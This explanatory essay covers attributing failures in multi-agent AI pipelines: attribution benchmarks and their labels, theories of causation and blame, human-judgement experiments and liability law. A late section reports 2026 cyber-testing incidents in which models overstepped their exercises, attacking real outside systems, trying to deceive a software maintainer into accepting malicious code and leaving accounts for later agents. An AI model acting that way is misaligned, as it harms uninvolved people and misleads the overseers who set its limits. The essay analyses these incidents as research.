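1. *Find where the failure shows.* From the task alone, a model lists what success requires, here a purchase within 30 days. EMFA then looks through the last five steps for the one that delivers the result. That is the check, which releases the money for an order that doesn't qualify.
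2. *Build the graph.* EMFA draws an arrow from each step that produces a piece of information to each step that uses it. The action uses the plan's claim about the date, and the check uses the refund order.
3. *Trace the error.* Going backwards from the check, EMFA keeps only the steps whose output reached it, so an irrelevant greeting drops out. Going forwards again, a model marks where wrong information enters, passes on, changes or gets corrected. The wrong date enters at the plan, and neither later step corrects it.
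4. *Choose candidates.* The earliest uncorrected error with real consequences has priority. A later step qualifies only if it adds a new error, substantially changes the old one or makes an important decision about how the run proceeds. The plan qualifies and the action does not, while the approval might count as such a decision.
5. *Imagine the repair.* For each candidate, a model judges whether a minimal correction would have prevented the failure. It would for both the plan and the check. EMFA's rules then prefer the step that introduced the error to steps that carried it out, passed it on or exposed it, so the answer is the plan.

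A separate search looks for agents that keep repeating something that doesn't work, and contributes at most two more candidates. On the short algorithm-generated runs, leaving out this search lowers step-level accuracy from 50% to 33%. On the long hand-crafted runs, leaving it out makes little difference, but leaving out the error tracing lowers accuracy from 33% to 2%.

This procedure never reruns any part of the pipeline. In its last stage, a model only predicts what a correction would have done. Its tie-breaking rules also deserve some suspicion, since they decide questions such as whether the agent that wrote a plan or the agent that followed it is responsible. Such rules can raise the score by matching the annotators' habits without making the method better at finding causes.

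### Results on the same runs

The table gives step-level accuracy on Who&When for methods run without access to the correct answer. All the figures are as reported by Liao and colleagues, but some are their own and others come from the original papers.

| Method | Approach | Hand-crafted | Algorithm-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| random choice | none | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| whole log at once | model as judge | 5.2% | 15.9% |
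| one step at a time | model as judge | 6.9% | 17.8% |
| AgenTracer | trained on failures | 20.7% | 37.3% |
| CHIEF | dependency graph | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | error propagation | 32.8% | 50.0% |

Methods have improved since those first tests, but it is less certain which one is best. EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the hand-crafted set is only two runs out of 58, and the methods use different base models. EMFA did best with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and worse with three newer open models, so its scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

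Knowing the correct answer helps, and a developer working through a test set usually has it. With the answer, CHIEF reaches 52.0% on the algorithm-generated runs and DCFA 53.2%. The best score on the hand-crafted runs is 41.4%, from FAMAS, which reruns the task many times and compares the runs statistically. FAMAS uses about 430,000 tokens per failure, nearly eight times as many as CHIEF, and scores only 23.8% on the algorithm-generated runs, which are shorter. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer runs provide more data for its statistical comparison.

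### What the labels rest on

All of these scores measure agreement with experts who judged what a correction would have done. For Who&When, one of three experts first labelled each log, marking a step and noting any doubt. They were unsure of 15–30% of their labels. The group discussed the uncertain labels until everyone agreed, and then each expert reviewed another's work. The initial labelling took 84 hours in all, partly because the experts sometimes had to visit the web pages the agents had used. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging which of several mistakes was most serious can be subjective.

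The experts may also have lacked information they needed. Who&When's logs mainly contain what the agents wrote, without the full text each agent read beforehand. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, developers can't reliably find the responsible step from such logs. TraceElephant therefore also records the agents' inputs for 220 failed runs. Removing those inputs and the description of the system lowered the accuracy of its best log-reading method from 30% to 17%.

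Even with complete records, experts don't always agree on which agent or step was responsible for a failure. Before any discussion, TraceElephant's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is respectable for such a difficult judgment, but settling the remaining disagreements through discussion doesn't show that the agreed answers are correct.

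*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreements between its annotators in the data. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreements were about what the agents should have done. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first and mark the step where they wrote code instead, while another might consider it fine to start with code.

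These figures overstate the problem for Who&When, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. Two people may agree on the worst mistake and still disagree about how many minor ones to list. But the difficulty in the example about searching and coding applies to any definition that relies on a "correct" action, because which action is correct depends on the strategy one has in mind.

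In and colleagues go further and argue that language models look bad at this task mainly because benchmarks accept only one answer. They scored models on how well their rankings put the steps marked by more experts first, with 1 as a perfect score. The best model scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for a random ranking. Single-answer benchmarks probably do mark some good diagnoses as wrong, but the models still have plenty of room to improve on long runs even when several answers count.

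Ma and colleagues looked again at 29 of the hand-crafted Who&When runs and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and instead of reporting this, the agent clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the marked step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

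GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, while GPT-4o matched it in 44% and 24%. Ma and colleagues noticed the problem with the labels while comparing them with models' answers, so they may have been readier to doubt labels that the models had missed. Still, if close to half of the labels are disputable, a method that gains a few points may only be better at guessing the annotators' preferences.

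### Running the correction

The obvious way to settle such disputes is to make the correction and see what happens. The published Who&When logs don't contain the saved states needed for this, so Ma and colleagues collected new failures on the same tasks. Their experiment therefore tests a model's diagnoses rather than the experts' labels.

The DoVer system divides a failed run into separate attempts and has a model propose a faulty step in each. The model then rewrites the plan or the instruction at that step, and the agents continue from there three times. DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts a diagnosis as refuted if the agents carried out the correction in at least two runs but made little or no further progress. On the Who&When tasks, DoVer validated about 16% of diagnoses and refuted about 18%. Another 4–5% led to some progress without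 success.

The remaining 61% or so were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't or couldn't follow the correction. In one case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the browsing agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDF files, three more runs succeeded with corrections that had been inconclusive. An expert who marks a step as decisive assumes that the agent could have done it correctly, which may not be true if the agent lacks the right tool.

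DoVer also found that several corrections could each save the same run. A method can therefore be marked wrong for identifying a step whose correction would have saved the run, because the label is on an earlier step.

TraceElephant includes working copies of its agent systems, so a method can test a suspected step by rerunning the system. Rerunning raised step-level accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. This may be because a successful correction shows that changing a step could have saved the run, whereas TraceElephant labels the step at which failure became inevitable. For example, correcting the plan would save most refund runs, but TraceElephant would still label the check as the responsible step.

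Successful reruns can also mislead, because a rerun may succeed by chance even if the correction did nothing. In the refund pipeline, 60% of flawed plans lead to no harm. If DoVer reran the steps after the flawed plan three times without changing the plan, at least two runs would end well 65% of the time, and DoVer would count the "correction" as validated. With a sound plan, at least two runs would end well 99% of the time.

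DoVer's best result was on a set of school mathematics problems, where 49% of failed runs succeeded after correction. The agents had solved 91% of the problems at the first attempt, so some of the failures were probably bad luck that another try would have fixed. Continuing each failed run from the same point with the original message left in place would show how many. This check matters less for hard tasks, where agents seldom succeed by luck.

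## From causing an outcome to being to blame for it

Suppose the acting step in the refund pipeline reads only the plan, and the plan wrongly states that the customer qualifies. The acting step helps cause the harm by ordering the refund, but it could not have detected the mistake from what it read. Under most theories, blame also depends on what the agent knew or could have foreseen, and on whether it had a reasonable alternative.

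### What the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, based on the probabilities the agent assigned to each possible situation before acting:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation)

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one rifle holds live bullets and none of the marksmen knows which. All ten fire, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0 because their rifles held blanks. But each marksman had a one in ten chance of holding the live rifle, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

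If instead all ten rifles are loaded and every marksman knows it, the death would depend on any one shot only if the other nine marksmen held their fire. Each marksman therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/10 and, as before, a degree of blame of 1/10. So the same degree of blame can reflect either ignorance or redundancy, which are different excuses.

A measure from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, separates the two cases. It compares the action a with an alternative a′, using the agent's own probabilities:

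δ = max(0, P(outcome | do(a)) − P(outcome | do(a′)))

Each shot raises the probability of death by 1/10 if only one of the ten rifles is live, but not at all if all ten are live and the other nine shooters are certain to fire.

If the planner in the refund pipeline knows its plan is flawed, choosing it over a sound plan raises the chance of harm by 0.35. If the planner thinks there is only a 2% chance that the plan is flawed, the expected increase falls to 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent's beliefs are reasonable, so confidence would not excuse a planner that ignored the refund rules in its context.

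They also consider how bad the alternative would have been. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying, we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death, even though Bob's choice determined whether Tom lived. A checker could likewise prevent every bad refund by blocking every action, but 76% of the actions it reviews are harmless, and blocking those too would be a lot to give up to avoid blame.

### Raising the chance of harm, or of causing it

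Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives three conditions for an agent to be responsible for an outcome: the agent had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Beckers treats an AI system as having control whenever its program runs correctly, which sets aside the question of free will. Responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame, and an agent must be responsible before anyone can blame or praise it.

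The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed that an agent is responsible for an outcome if it caused the outcome and failed to minimise the probability of causing it. Beckers objects with a story about a bomb that explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin who controls switch 2 thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will turn on switch 1. The assassin turns on switch 2, the colleague does nothing, and the bomb explodes.

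Turning on switch 2 raised the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%, but it lowered the probability that the assassin's choice would be a cause of the explosion, from 60% to 40%. With switch 2 on, that choice causes the explosion only if the colleague does nothing. With switch 2 off, the wiring activates an extra detonator whenever switch 1 is on, so leaving switch 2 off would also have counted as a cause. The assassin is therefore not to blame under Braham and van Hees's condition, even though turning on switch 2 made the explosion certain.

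Considering only the probability of the outcome doesn't work either, because nobody would be responsible when all ten marksmen are sure that the others will shoot. Beckers therefore combines the two ideas. An agent whose action caused the outcome is responsible if it believed that some alternative would have:

1. made the outcome less likely, or
2. left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

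Under this rule, two checkers that knowingly approve a bad refund are both responsible, even if each is certain the other will approve it too.

Beckers also rejects the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause. If A loads a gun that B never fires, and C kills the prisoner, the definition correctly excludes A's loading as a cause of the death. But if C shoots only because B didn't, the loading counts as part of a cause, since the prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had fired it. Beckers's own definition excludes the loading because, without B firing, it was not a necessary part of any set of events sufficient for the death.

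These definitions all require probabilities that represent the agent's beliefs. For a language-model step, an investigator can establish what text the step received, but establishing what the model believed is much harder because its statements about its beliefs may be inaccurate.

### Whether an AI step breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law*, H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks a causal chain. Suppose someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken, a stranger pours petrol on the dying flames, and the forest burns down. On this view the stranger, not the smoker, caused the forest fire, although there would have been no fire without the cigarette. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, the smoker would have caused the fire.

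An AI step is partly like the stranger and partly like the breeze. When a user sets only a goal, the model chooses the means, often after comparing several options in writing, and another model might have chosen differently. This resembles a deliberate act. But Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems can choose to act otherwise. A company can also measure how often its acting step goes wrong after a flawed plan and prepare for those failures, much as people prepare for wind.

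Treating every AI step as a voluntary act would also have an odd result. In the refund run where all three steps went wrong, the checker's approval would break the causal chain, so the flawed plan and the harmful action would no longer count as causes. The only party left to hold liable would be the checker, a model that cannot pay damages. California's AB 316 bars one version of this argument. According to Srinivasan, a law student writing for the blog of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the law took effect in January 2026 and stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

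It therefore seems better to treat an AI step's choice as affecting what others could foresee. A user who asks for something harmless may deserve little blame if the model finds a criminal way to do it. A company that knew its model sometimes did this would deserve more blame, especially if it had a duty to prevent such behavior.

### How people judge chains that include an AI

Courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused an injury, so ordinary people's judgments matter. Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited 689 people in the UK and the US for five online experiments on these judgments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much each caused the losses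 and how much blame each deserved.

One experiment, with 159 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. The table gives the average ratings:

| Who decided what | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| user chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| user chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

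When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as much more of a cause than the AI, even though they thought the losses would have been about as likely without the user as without the AI. They were therefore not simply applying a but-for test.

Carro and Lagnado attribute the shift between the first two rows to the AI's autonomy, but the user's intentions also changed. The user wanted a crime in the first row and only money in the second. Letting the AI choose the goal as well gave it more autonomy, but did not significantly change how far participants thought the AI had caused the losses. The experiment therefore shows that people blame whoever chose the crime, but it is weaker evidence that autonomy itself matters.

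In another experiment, an AI ordered the hacking and a human carried it out. Participants gave the human a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that had carried out the same order, possibly because they assumed that a human can refuse. When the story included the AI's developer, participants rated the developer's causal role at about 80, whether the developer had ignored the results of a security test or never run one. They also rated the user's causal role lower than participants had when the story didn't mention a developer.

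The last experiment is the closest to a pipeline. It described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, participants gave the tool a causality rating of 78 and the language model 69, so they favoured the step that did the harm over the step that planned it. The user's rating was only 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI. The way an expert witness divides a system into parts could therefore affect how much a jury blames the user. (The two groups took part in separate experiments and differed in average age by about eight years, which might account for some of the gap.)

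*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, by Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, reports that people held a human driver more responsible than an AI driver for late arrivals. The two shared a simulated car, and the human knew about road closures while the AI knew about traffic. Partway through each trip, the AI asked whether to switch drivers, and the human decided. Fifty participants watched 16 late trips and rated how responsible each driver was.

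The trips formed eight pairs with identical routes and decisions. The opposite decision would have got the car there on time in only one trip of each pair. Participants held the human 6.5 points more responsible when the opposite decision would have worked, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.8, so the effect may be zero. They also held the human more responsible for decisions that were wrong given what the human knew at the time.

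The AI's ratings followed a simpler pattern and depended almost entirely on how long it had driven. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between its ratings and its driving time across trips, although the ratings did not vary much. The human had the final say in this study and neither driver did anything illegal, which may explain why the results differ from those of the hacking stories.

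### Models that acted outside their tests

Several cybersecurity tests in 2026 raised these questions about real events. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models broke into outside systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code.

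Internet access, the instructions and the models' own choices all contributed to these events. Internet access was a but-for cause in every case, since a model without it could not have reached anyone outside. The access was a mistake in Anthropic's tests, but AISI had allowed it deliberately so that agents could download tools.

But most runs with the same access went as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5 and one of 35 (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference suggests that the choice of model mattered as well as the network. However, the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

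Anthropic did not know that its test environment was connected to the internet, so any blame for the connection depends on whether a reasonable check would have found it. AISI knew its agents had internet access but did not expect them to use it against people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

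The instructions were flawed in both cases. Anthropic found that all four prompts said there was no internet access and that none listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised and reran parts of the transcript, the model went ahead much less often, so better instructions would probably have helped.

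AISI had not told its agents to leave outside people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The remaining considerations are the models' choices and whether the models knew that their targets were real. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written. One of Anthropic's tests resembles the legal question of what a reasonable person would have realised. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident without the preceding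 text. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. However, the missing text included the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model some reason to expect a simulation.

AISI (2026) replayed its own incident in an imitation of the original environment and changed what it told Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies.

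These findings weaken the excuse that the model mistakenly believed the target was not real. If it attacks just as often after being told that the target is real, that belief probably did not lead to the attack. But the replay was itself a simulation, so a model that doubted the statement about a real person was right to do so. A model's answer to a direct question may also differ from whatever guided its actions. Anthropic's reruns of its own incident gave a somewhat different result, since Mythos 5 stood down when the evidence was unambiguous. The scenarios differed, and a model may find a bare statement in a test less convincing than evidence from the network.

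Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because the recommendation concerns what the model is likely to do next and does not depend on whether a model can deserve blame. The people who built the tests and trained the models could foresee some of the risk and had alternatives, so they can bear blame whether or not the model can.

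AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its incident, mainly because a human maintainer refused the malicious code. Under Beckers's definition, nobody is responsible for a harm that did not happen. The agent's conduct still raised the chance of harm, much as a harmful action in the refund pipeline does even when the checker blocks it.

### What a court would need to know

AISI and Anthropic could investigate because they had transcripts of the runs. A court may have much less evidence, especially when one company's agent hands work to another's. Srinivasan describes a chain in which an agent from company X passes a task to one from company Y, which calls a third from company Z. No person chose that combination, and the company that deployed the first agent may not know the others took part.

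Existing legal rules fit this situation badly. The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance. An employer's liability for its agents depends on someone having authorised what they did. A court can divide fault among several wrongdoers only if it can tell what each contributed, and Srinivasan argues that telling this is nearly impossible without a record of the instructions and data that agents passed on at each handoff. AB 316 rules out a defence but does not settle which of the three companies should pay.

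Suppose separate companies supplied the planner, the acting step and the checker in the refund pipeline, and only the payment record survives. The court would know that the action was harmful and that the checker missed it, but not whether the plan was flawed. Because two thirds of harmful runs begin with a flawed plan, a court that decides only by what is more likely than not would find against the planner's supplier every time, including the third of cases in which the plan was sound.

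Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, with a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. In the refund case, such a log would show whether the plan was flawed. The court would also need a working copy of the pipeline that experts could rerun to find out what a sound plan would have changed.

Even then, each supplier's share of the loss would depend on how it is calculated. Srinivasan also suggests that legislators set the allocation rule in advance. They could make every developer liable for the whole loss, divide liability in proportion to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. Only the proportional rule requires the court to quantify each company's contribution before the victim can recover the full loss.
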